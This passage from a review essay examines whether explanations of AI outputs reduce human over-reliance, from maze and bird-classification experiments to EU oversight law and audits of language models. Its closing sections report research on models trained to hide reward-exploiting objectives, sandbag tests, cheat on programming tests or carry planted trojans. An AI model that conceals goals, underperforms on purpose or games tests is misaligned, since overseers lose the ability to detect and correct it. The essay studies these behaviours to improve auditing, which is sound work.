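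Vasconcelos and colleagues turn the point about effort into a general account of over-reliance. They argue that people weigh the costs and benefits of checking the AI against those of simply accepting its answer, though not necessarily consciously. A simplified version makes the logic clearer. Suppose a correct answer is worth b, the AI is right with probability p, and checking costs c but always leads to the right answer. Accepting the AI's answer is worth pb on average, and checking is worth b − c, so checking pays when:

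c < (1 − p)b

With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a reward of 50 cents, checking is worthwhile if it takes less than 10 cents' worth of effort. Suppose that solving a large maze alone takes 15 cents' worth of effort, following written directions through it takes 14, and following a highlighted path takes 4. Only the highlighted path makes checking worthwhile. In a small maze that takes 2 cents' worth of effort to solve, people would check anyway, so an explanation would make little difference. The formula also implies that people have less reason to check a more accurate AI.

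To test the account, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation showed the AI's route, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighted routes reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) compared with the suggestion alone. They made no detectable difference in the smallest (10 by 10) or medium-sized (25 by 25) mazes, although the account had predicted a reduction in the medium-sized ones too. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", led to more over-reliance than highlighted routes and were no better than the suggestion alone. In another version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. Raising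 the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze also reduced over-reliance.

The written directions did not increase over-reliance, which counts against the idea, at least in mazes, that any explanation makes people trust an AI more. Money did reduce over-reliance, which shows that it isn't a fixed habit. The comparisons between types of explanation are less secure than the others, because Vasconcelos and colleagues later recruited the people who saw written directions or blue routes and compared them with participants from the first study, instead of assigning everyone at random.

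The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or 50 for doing it with an explanation as well. Those who chose the explanation were then offered less to do a maze with one (25 credits), and those who refused it were offered more (75). After five choices, the difference between 100 and the final offer showed how much pay a person would give up for the explanation. In medium-sized mazes, people gave up about 19 credits more for highlighted routes than for written directions.

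Participants also gave up about 17 credits more for highlighted routes in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, although the routes had not detectably reduced over-reliance in either. They may therefore have been paying to save effort rather than to avoid mistakes. If so, people would rate an explanation highly if it made checking the answer easier, which would also improve their performance, but they would do the same if it only made accepting the answer feel easier, which would not.

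Concept explanations rarely let people check a model's answer as conclusively as they can in a maze. A route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, whereas the melanoma model can be wrong even when every characteristic listed in its explanation is present. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used perfect explanations, and that the highlights common in image classification show less completely what a model does.

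The sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues seems to meet the conditions for success, yet seeing the concepts didn't help people resist wrong labels. This may be because participants who found a wrong concept still didn't know whether it had changed the label.

### Preference as a condition of use

Preference also matters because people don't use tools they dislike. Suppose one explanation raises accuracy by 4 points when people read it, but they find it tedious and read it in only a fifth of cases. Another adds 2 points when read, and people read it in four-fifths of cases. The first raises overall accuracy by 0.8 points and the second by 1.6. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people will pay attention to a system at all, and recommend using ratings alongside performance measures.

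Preference and performance conflict most for designs that force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise a later experiment by Buçinca's group in which such designs reduced over-reliance, but people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The designs also made people follow correct advice less often. An employer could require staff to use such a tool, but users of a bird app would probably delete it.

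People may also want to learn from explanations, which could make an explanation worth having even if it doesn't improve their immediate accuracy. Fourteen of the 20 Merlin users hoped to learn from the explanations so that they could identify birds without the app, twice as many as said they would use them to decide when to trust it. Some also wanted to know how to take photographs that the app would recognise more easily. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments, by Goyal and colleagues and by Pazzani and colleagues, in which explanations helped beginners learn to distinguish birds, although these learners had only two species to choose from.

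But popularity is an advantage only if the explanation does some good. If it makes wrong answers more convincing, as written explanations did for chest X-rays, wider use would spread the harm. Two Merlin users raised this worry. One feared that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach learners something false. The other thought such an explanation might make people insist on the mistake, and that the app would then learn from the wrong records they submitted.

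## How far the experiments resemble real decisions

Merlin's users choose the app themselves and point it at birds they have just seen. In the experiments, most participants judged pictures that researchers had selected, usually in a single session. The table compares the conditions in the main cases.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | AI | AI's error rate | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
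| Colin and colleagues | 723 people online | Predict one of 2 labels | Real | 50% on huskies and foxes | 3 rounds of 5 examples and 7 predictions |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 125 online workers | Predict one of 4 scenes | Real | Doesn't affect the score | 5 or 10 photographs |
| Müller and Klausing | 59 people from a university pool | Rate verdicts of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" | Simulated | 50% | 128 trials in 1 to 1.5 hours |
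| Sixt and colleagues | 192 people online | Judge whether 5 attributes are relevant | Real | Doesn't affect the score | 50 pictures |
| Kim and colleagues, HIVE | 950 online workers | Judge one label or choose among 4 | Real | Right and wrong labels scored separately | One online task |
| Furby and colleagues, skin images | 12 dermatology experts | Choose one of 2 diagnoses | Real | 30% | 10 images |
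| Furby and colleagues, Blackjack | 104 people, mostly university staff and students | Choose one of 3 moves | Real | About 1% or 19% in testing | 14 games |
| Bogani and colleagues | 705 people online | Choose one of 2 classes | Real | 20% | 10 items |
| Chanda and colleagues | 116 clinicians | Melanoma or nevus | Real | About 19% in testing | 15 images, twice with the AI |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 students and analysts | Explore a model | Real | Varied by class | 86 minutes on average |

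Many of these tasks imitate decisions with serious consequences, but no answer affected a patient or a person on a railway line. Participants had little to lose. Those in the email and sparrow studies earned £1.30 and a chance of a £5 bonus, and the Blackjack players didn't bet. In the maze experiments, a higher reward reduced over-reliance, so people may check more carefully at work, though they may also have less time to do so.

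### What participants know

A dermatologist can dispute an explanation that lists "thick reticular or branched lines" for a mole, but an online worker has no good way to do so. Even so, explanations don't necessarily help experts more than novices. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes one experiment in which explanations improved novices' performance and worsened experts', and another in which experts gained from examples and novices from highlighted features.

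Some designs also withhold information that people would normally use. HIVE's participants couldn't see the names of the predicted species, whereas a birder who reads "Le Conte's sparrow" might reject the label because the species doesn't live nearby. The email study left out the senders' addresses, which many people would check first. These choices help isolate the effect of the explanation, but they take away other ways of catching a mistake. People with the full information might therefore accept fewer wrong labels and gain less from the concepts.

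Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 papers with user studies from leading conferences on AI and human-computer interaction. Studies that needed no special expertise and gave each participant only one condition averaged about 350 participants. Studies with experts were much smaller; one had 14 medical professionals and another had five radiologists. Tests of how well people understood a model most often used financial tasks, followed by image classification. The survey lists eight papers under concept-based explanations and more than 30 under explanations that score or highlight input features, so its general conclusions come mostly from studies of other kinds of explanation.

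Newer reviews also show that studies with lay people tend to be large and studies with experts small. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, nearly all with novices. These experiments had 309 participants on average, and 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that 75 of 82 studies mainly involved people with medical knowledge, but the average study had 34.5 participants.

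It is harder to say how common experts are across the whole field, because many studies don't report what participants knew about the subject. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies, of which only 57 reported this, and 35 of those 57 used experts. Of the 121 studies, 81 had fewer than 100 participants.

Most papers on explainable AI may involve no participants. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. The percentage is probably too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" but not "user study". They point out that even a tenfold correction would give only 7%.

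### Errors, feedback and practice

People have less reason to check a model that makes fewer errors. In the earlier maze calculation, checking an AI that was wrong 20% of the time was worth up to 10 cents. With an error rate of 1%, checking would be worth at most half a cent. People who check an experimental model carefully may therefore stop checking a more accurate one at work.

Researchers have a practical reason to include many errors. The email model was wrong on 7.7% of its test emails. At that rate, about 45% of participants would have seen no mistakes in ten emails, so their answers could not have been used to measure over-reliance. Bogani and colleagues therefore showed every participant exactly two mistakes.

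Bogani and colleagues expect that people would be less sure of themselves when choosing among more classes, which could make concepts more valuable. But the model would usually need more concepts too, which could overwhelm people.

Participants in the email and sparrow studies never learned whether their answers were right. Bogani and colleagues argue that this is realistic, because people often can't verify a decision immediately, and that it limits learning between items. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which 302 people judged whether reviews were genuine. They also got no feedback, so that their trust in the AI would stay constant. Withholding feedback makes the items easier to compare, but trust at work can change as people discover mistakes. The Blackjack players did see a score based on wins and losses, but it was an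 unreliable guide to how well they had decided, because a good move can still lose.

People who see only ten items and get no feedback also have little chance to learn a model's tendencies. Someone who used the sparrow model every day might learn to ignore its "striped chest" box, which was blue for nearly every bird, and so do better than the participants. But daily users might also stop reading the boxes altogether.

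### Does a long series of tasks cause over-reliance?

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, suspected that experiments might cause over-reliance by tiring participants. They listed earlier studies in which people made 20 to 50 decisions in a row.

In one study, researchers asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options. An AI suggested an answer, and some participants also saw the words that had influenced the suggestion. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, with one wrong suggestion per block. One group completed all ten blocks in a single session. The other received one block at a time on WhatsApp, with at least an hour between blocks.

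Over the series, people spent less time on each biography and agreed with the AI more often. For people who completed the series in one session, the fitted trend implies that over-reliance rose by about 13 percentage points from the first block to the last. Without explanations, their time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

If tiredness caused the over-reliance, short sessions should have reduced it. Over-reliance fell slightly among people who had short sessions without explanations, but it rose among those who had short sessions with explanations. An analysis of the block averages showed more over-reliance with short sessions overall, but it treated the blocks as separate evidence even though the same people answered all of them. A few trusting participants could therefore have raised a group's figure in every block. When Zhang and colleagues compared individuals instead,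 the difference between long and short sessions was not significant (p = 0.208).

The experiment therefore does not establish the cause. Participants may have become tired or bored, or they may have come to trust the AI more as they used it, which could also happen at work. The short sessions may also have been tiring, since participants complained that there were too many of them.

Even if long series of decisions cause over-reliance, this would explain little of the results of the shortest concept experiments, because the same trend implies a rise of only about 1.5 points between the first five decisions and the next five. The effect could matter more in the second railway experiment, where people rated 128 sets of pictures.

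### How many people it takes to detect four points

On sparrows, people with editable concepts were four points more accurate than people who saw only the label (83% against 79%). A rough calculation shows how large a study must be to detect such a difference reliably. It assumes two separate groups, ten items per person, a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is then:

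n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

Here d is the difference and s is the standard deviation of people's scores, a measure of how widely they vary. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If everyone had an 81% chance of getting each item right, luck alone would give s a value of about 12 points. People also differ in skill, so 15 points is a more reasonable guess:

n = 2 × 7.84 × (15 / 4)² ≈ 220

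A study with four groups would need about 880 people. If it corrected for comparing every pair of groups, as Bogani and colleagues did, it would need about 340 per group, or 1,360 in all. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest difference that a study with groups of a given size could reliably detect, before any such correction.

| Experiment | Total participants | People per group | Detectable difference |
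|---|---|---|---|
| Furby and colleagues, skin images | 12 | 6 | About 24 points |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 125 | 25 in most groups | About 12 points |
| Bogani and colleagues | 705 in two studies | At least 85 | About 6 points |

The figures for the first two experiments are probably too optimistic, because the formula is less exact for small groups and people's scores vary more when the task is harder. Bogani and colleagues had calculated in advance that they needed 85 people per group, but that was to answer a different question, whether the effect of the support depended on both the item's true class and whether the model was right.

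This calculation doesn't apply to the second railway experiment, because each of its 59 participants rated every combination of features. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation between them, so 59 people were enough to show that any average preference about the background was small. The melanoma study also compared clinicians with themselves, and its 116 clinicians were enough to suggest that a four-point gain from the explanations was unlikely.

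A study can also use fewer participants if each one gets more items. With 40 items instead of ten, luck would affect the scores less, and about 115 people per group would be enough. But a longer series might change how people behave, as it seemed to with the biographies.

### What artificial tasks do well

An artificial task can have a known answer, such as the colour bias planted in the pictures of Peeky and Stretchy. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, as Baer and colleagues did with the position of their heatmap, whereas in a clinic a new explanation might come with a new model, a new screen and extra training. In an experiment, researchers can also show people dozens of wrong diagnoses without harming a patient.

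These advantages are greatest when the question is whether something can happen at all. The second railway experiment, for example, shows that people can be indifferent to a repeated background, but it doesn't show how often railway inspectors would miss such a fault.

Changing only the realism of the material can also change the results. Rong and colleagues describe a study of self-driving cars in which explanations increased trust when participants saw a simulation, but not when they saw footage of real roads. They recommend keeping a simplified task close to the intended application, since even slight differences may make the results invalid for that application.

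### From the laboratory to the workplace

Researchers can combine control and realism by running several studies in sequence. For the melanoma model, the first study could test, without participants, whether the diagnosis depends on the displayed characteristics. Rong and colleagues say that most experiments with people don't check this thoroughly, and may therefore measure only how people react to something that looks like an explanation.

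A laboratory experiment could plant known errors in the concepts and test whether people notice them. Lay people could take part after some training, since the aim would be to compare designs cheaply. Researchers would randomly assign them to see only the label, see the label and the concepts, or check every concept.

The best design would have dermatologists judge old cases with confirmed diagnoses. They would see the patient's age and history as well as the photograph, and the model would make mistakes at its usual rate. If the model were wrong on 5% of lesions, it would take about 2,000 judgements to get 100 on cases it got wrong, so the study would need many dermatologists or many cases per dermatologist.

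Next, the same dermatologists could use the system for several weeks and receive the confirmed diagnoses after a delay, as they might in a clinic. Tracking over-reliance each week would show whether they learn the model's weaknesses or stop checking its output. Rong and colleagues say that the difference between using explanations once and using them repeatedly still needs to be studied thoroughly.

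The last study would take place in working clinics. Some clinics, chosen at random, would show the diagnosis with its explanation, and the others would show the diagnosis alone. Researchers would record missed melanomas, unnecessary removals and the time spent per patient. They would also have to follow up patients whose moles the doctors left in place, or they would not learn of many of the melanomas that both doctor and model had missed.

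## What the results mean for human oversight of AI systems

A dermatologist who rejects an AI system's wrong diagnosis and an engineer who refuses to install a faulty model both oversee AI, but they need different things from an explanation. The dermatologist judges one output at a time and can override it. The engineer, or an outside auditor, examines the whole model for faults that may appear only on certain inputs.

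The HIVE studies and the experiments on melanomas, chest X-rays, emails, sparrows and Blackjack put people in the dermatologist's position. The experiments on the black border, the hospital tag and the invented animals put people in the auditor's position, as did the second railway experiment, where participants could notice that the AI seemed to use the background. The tests of how well people predict a model are relevant to both roles, but only indirectly.

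### What EU law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output.

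These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for specified uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

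The article mentions interpretation tools only as something to take into account, so it doesn't require anyone to display concepts. A provider might still offer a concept display as part of its oversight measures. The table lists what a study could measure for each ability, with a relevant result from the earlier experiments.

| Ability | Possible measure | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice anomalies | Faults found, and false alarms | With CRP, people detected the border's influence in 89% of real cases and reported it in 27% of the others |
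| Resist automation bias | Agreement with wrong outputs | Clinicians agreed with 63.0% of wrong melanoma diagnoses without explanations and 67.9% with them, a difference within chance |
| Interpret the output | Predictions of the model's outputs | With CRAFT, people predicted 94.5% of outputs on huskies but 52.2% on foxes |
| Override the output | Correct decisions when the model is wrong | On emails, people were right 68% of the time with visible concepts and 55% with only the label |

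The law refers to awareness of automation bias, but people can be aware of it and still follow bad advice. The instructions in the sparrow study warned participants not to trust the model blindly, but its wrong labels probably misled people anyway.

To show that a concept display serves the purpose of Article 14, a provider would therefore need evidence about decisions. Like the trials proposed earlier for the melanoma model, the study would compare the output alone with the output and its concepts. It would count both the wrong outputs that users accept and the right ones that they reject. In a two-class task where the model is right with probability p, the display changes accuracy by:

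(1 − p) × fall in over-reliance − p × rise in under-reliance

If the model is right 95% of the time, a display that cuts over-reliance by 20 percentage points adds one point to accuracy. A rise in under-reliance of just over one point would cancel that gain. The provider should also report the two kinds of error separately, because Article 14 is about reducing risk and missing a melanoma, for example, usually does more harm than removing a benign mole.

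For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each person accepts 60% of wrong matches. If their mistakes are independent, they will both accept 36% of wrong matches. But if both see the same persuasive explanation, they may make the same mistakes, and the figure could approach 60%. Testing overseers one at a time would not show how often both accept the same wrong match.

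### Concept-like features in language models

An auditor of a language model has no ready-made list of concepts like the list of bird parts. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) behind the feature browsers mentioned earlier can find candidate concepts without anyone naming them first. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applied an SAE to a model that sorts news articles into four topics.

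The model splits an article into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one of its layers represents each token as 768 numbers. The SAE learns to rebuild those numbers from a set of 6,144 features, using at most eight features for any token:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₆₁₄₄d₆₁₄₄

Here h is the list of 768 numbers, b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction and each z is that feature's strength. All but eight of the strengths are zero. One feature responded to sports statistics. Kerrigan and colleagues also rank features by how often they appear in a given kind of mistake, such as technology articles that the model labels as business, so an auditor can look at the most frequent features first.

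People can often tell what such features respond to. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used an odd-one-out test like the one for CRAFT's concepts, with short texts instead of image crops, and reported 65% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. But they tested themselves, so other people might do worse. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), the combined judgements of five medical experts correctly predicted whether a feature would respond to a passage in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers drew these features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so a typical feature would probably be harder to predict.

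Such checks are slow. Participants in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) took an average of 25 minutes to work through two features of an image model. At that pace, one person would need about 1,280 hours to work through all 6,144 features of the news model. Researchers therefore leave most of this work to language models, and some evidence suggests that language models are adequate for it. In *C²R* (2026), three people and a language model agreed on 97.3% of judgements about whether a feature would be active.

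None of this shows that the features help anyone find a fault. Kerrigan and colleagues came closest by giving five doctoral students half an hour to explore the news model and its errors. The students liked the tool, but the study had no comparison group and no measure of success. Some students found features with high error rates but couldn't tell from the short snippets whether the model or the original label was wrong.

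### People looking for planted flaws

Marks and colleagues tested human auditors more directly in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. Teams who didn't know the objective then used auditing tools to look for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. It also describes an exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

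Three of the four teams found a concealed objective without being told what it was, a task that participants in the image experiments rarely faced. But that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed. A team that knows the answer can't repeat the audit without a tool, so researchers would have to compare separate teams. To reliably detect an increase in the success rate from 50% to 75%, they would need about 58 teams with the tool and 58 without.

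Multiple-choice questions make larger studies possible. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 "trojans" in an image classifier. Each links a trigger to an unrelated label, so the classifier may, for example, label a picture containing a fork as "cicada". Four triggers were small patches, four were visual styles such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects.

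The researchers tested nine tools that produce pictures meant to reveal what triggers a given label. Most generate artificial images, but one searches for suitable natural ones. For each tool, 100 people saw its pictures for all 12 trojans and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools together.

No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time, although people using the best one did far better than the 12.5% expected from guessing. People did best with the combination of tools, but its lead could have been due to chance. None of the tools generally worked for the visual styles. Pictures of what activated the network's inner units helped less than pictures of what activated the output for the label itself. This is a reason for caution about concept methods, which also rely on a network's inner parts.

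Casper and colleagues expect that real faults may be much harder to find than planted trojans, since planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link. Participants also chose from a list that included the right answer, so they knew of a possible fault and only had to recognise it. The hospital-tag experiment suggested that discovering an unknown spurious feature is harder than confirming a known one.

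### Readable features and useful features

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used 90 SAEs on three language models to examine whether readable features are also the most useful ones. If they were, developers could improve SAEs by making them easier to read. The researchers scored how well a description of a feature predicts when it will be active, and how well the feature works for "steering", which means strengthening it inside the model to change what the model writes.

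Readability and steering scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had a rank correlation of 0.30. This means the more readable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no relationship. The relationship disappeared after the researchers selected the features most effective for steering.

Language models did the scoring for both measures, and nobody used the features to supervise anything. The result is a reason to test usefulness separately from readability, but it doesn't show that readable features fail to help people. A feature that is poor for steering might still help an auditor notice a problem.

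A feature that is easy to interpret can also mislead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that many features that seem to represent reasoning are better explained as responses to wording that often accompanies it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes tests on randomised language models, which had learned nothing. In several settings, sparse autoencoders on these models scored about as high on interpretability as those on trained models. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the model computes what the label describes.

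### When an AI agent reads the explanation

Because human audits are slow, researchers increasingly test auditing tools by giving them to AI agents instead of people. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit overall. The best tool, which used another language model to write many texts for the model being tested to continue, raised the figure to 58.0%.

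SAEs did help with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. For one version of the model with this bias, the agent's success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed relevant features about programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions and failed to identify the cheating.

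Testing on planted behaviours may also make the tools look more effective than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines odd behaviours that language models developed without anyone planting them. In one case, a model misread a line of code because two of its inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

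An agent had to predict whether such a change would alter a model's behaviour. With a sparse autoencoder, it could see up to 2,400 feature descriptions per question, yet it predicted no better than an agent that had only read the conversation. Two other tools that describe a model's inner activity didn't help either, and the result was the same with agents from three companies.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often stands out because it activates features unrelated to the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the text. The tools' outputs mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. Participants in the sparrow study likewise couldn't tell whether a wrong concept had changed the label.

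These results don't settle whether SAEs help people. A capable agent can infer a lot from the conversation alone, so it may gain less from SAEs than a person would. But if agents interpret the features, it matters less whether people can understand each one, and more whether they can check the agent's conclusion. An auditor who receives a fluent report must decide whether to accept one piece of advice, as the dermatologist did. The auditor could over-rely on that report, as doctors did on written explanations of chest X-rays.

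Direct experiments give the auditor a better way to check. Anyone can rename the inputs and count the errors again without understanding any features. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an agent found planted flaws in 96% of runs just by querying the models, and further queries could check every claim it made. However, the flaws were large, the agent knew which kinds to look for, and a simple script written for the purpose found all of them.

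### From sparrows to frontier models

Some lessons from the studies of bird and skin images probably apply to the most capable language models, because they are more about the users than the model. Users' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its value, and an accurate description can make a wrong conclusion more convincing. Optional tools may also go unused, as the sparrow model's editable concepts often did. Sheshadri and colleagues' agents didn't use one of the tools in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

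The benefits of concept-based explanations are less likely to carry over to the oversight of language models. A user can check "striped chest" against the photograph, but can't tell from a text whether the model represents the situation as a possible test. Unlike a concept bottleneck, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only approximates the activity of one layer, and what it leaves out can still affect the answer. Judging a long answer or a series of actions is also much harder than using six concepts to choose between two birds.

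Unlike the bird classifiers, a language model may also hide a fault. In AuditBench, the agent's success rate across tools averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The groups differed in how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model not to disclose it. Even these experiments used models much weaker than today's best, so their results may not hold for frontier models.

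The best case for concept tools is that they can suggest what to test. Their suggestions don't have to be right often if they are cheap to check. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at one to two dollars, so if only one suspicion in 20 proved correct, finding a fault would cost at most about $40 on average. The tools may matter most for questions that can't be answered with a simple experiment. For example, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for signs that its models recognise a test without saying so. But nobody knows the right answers in such cases, so it is hard to tell how far to trust the tools.

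Finding no fault with SAEs is much weaker evidence than finding one. In half of its runs, the agent still missed the behaviour that SAEs most clearly helped it find. Seeing no suspicious features therefore gives an auditor little reason to approve the model.
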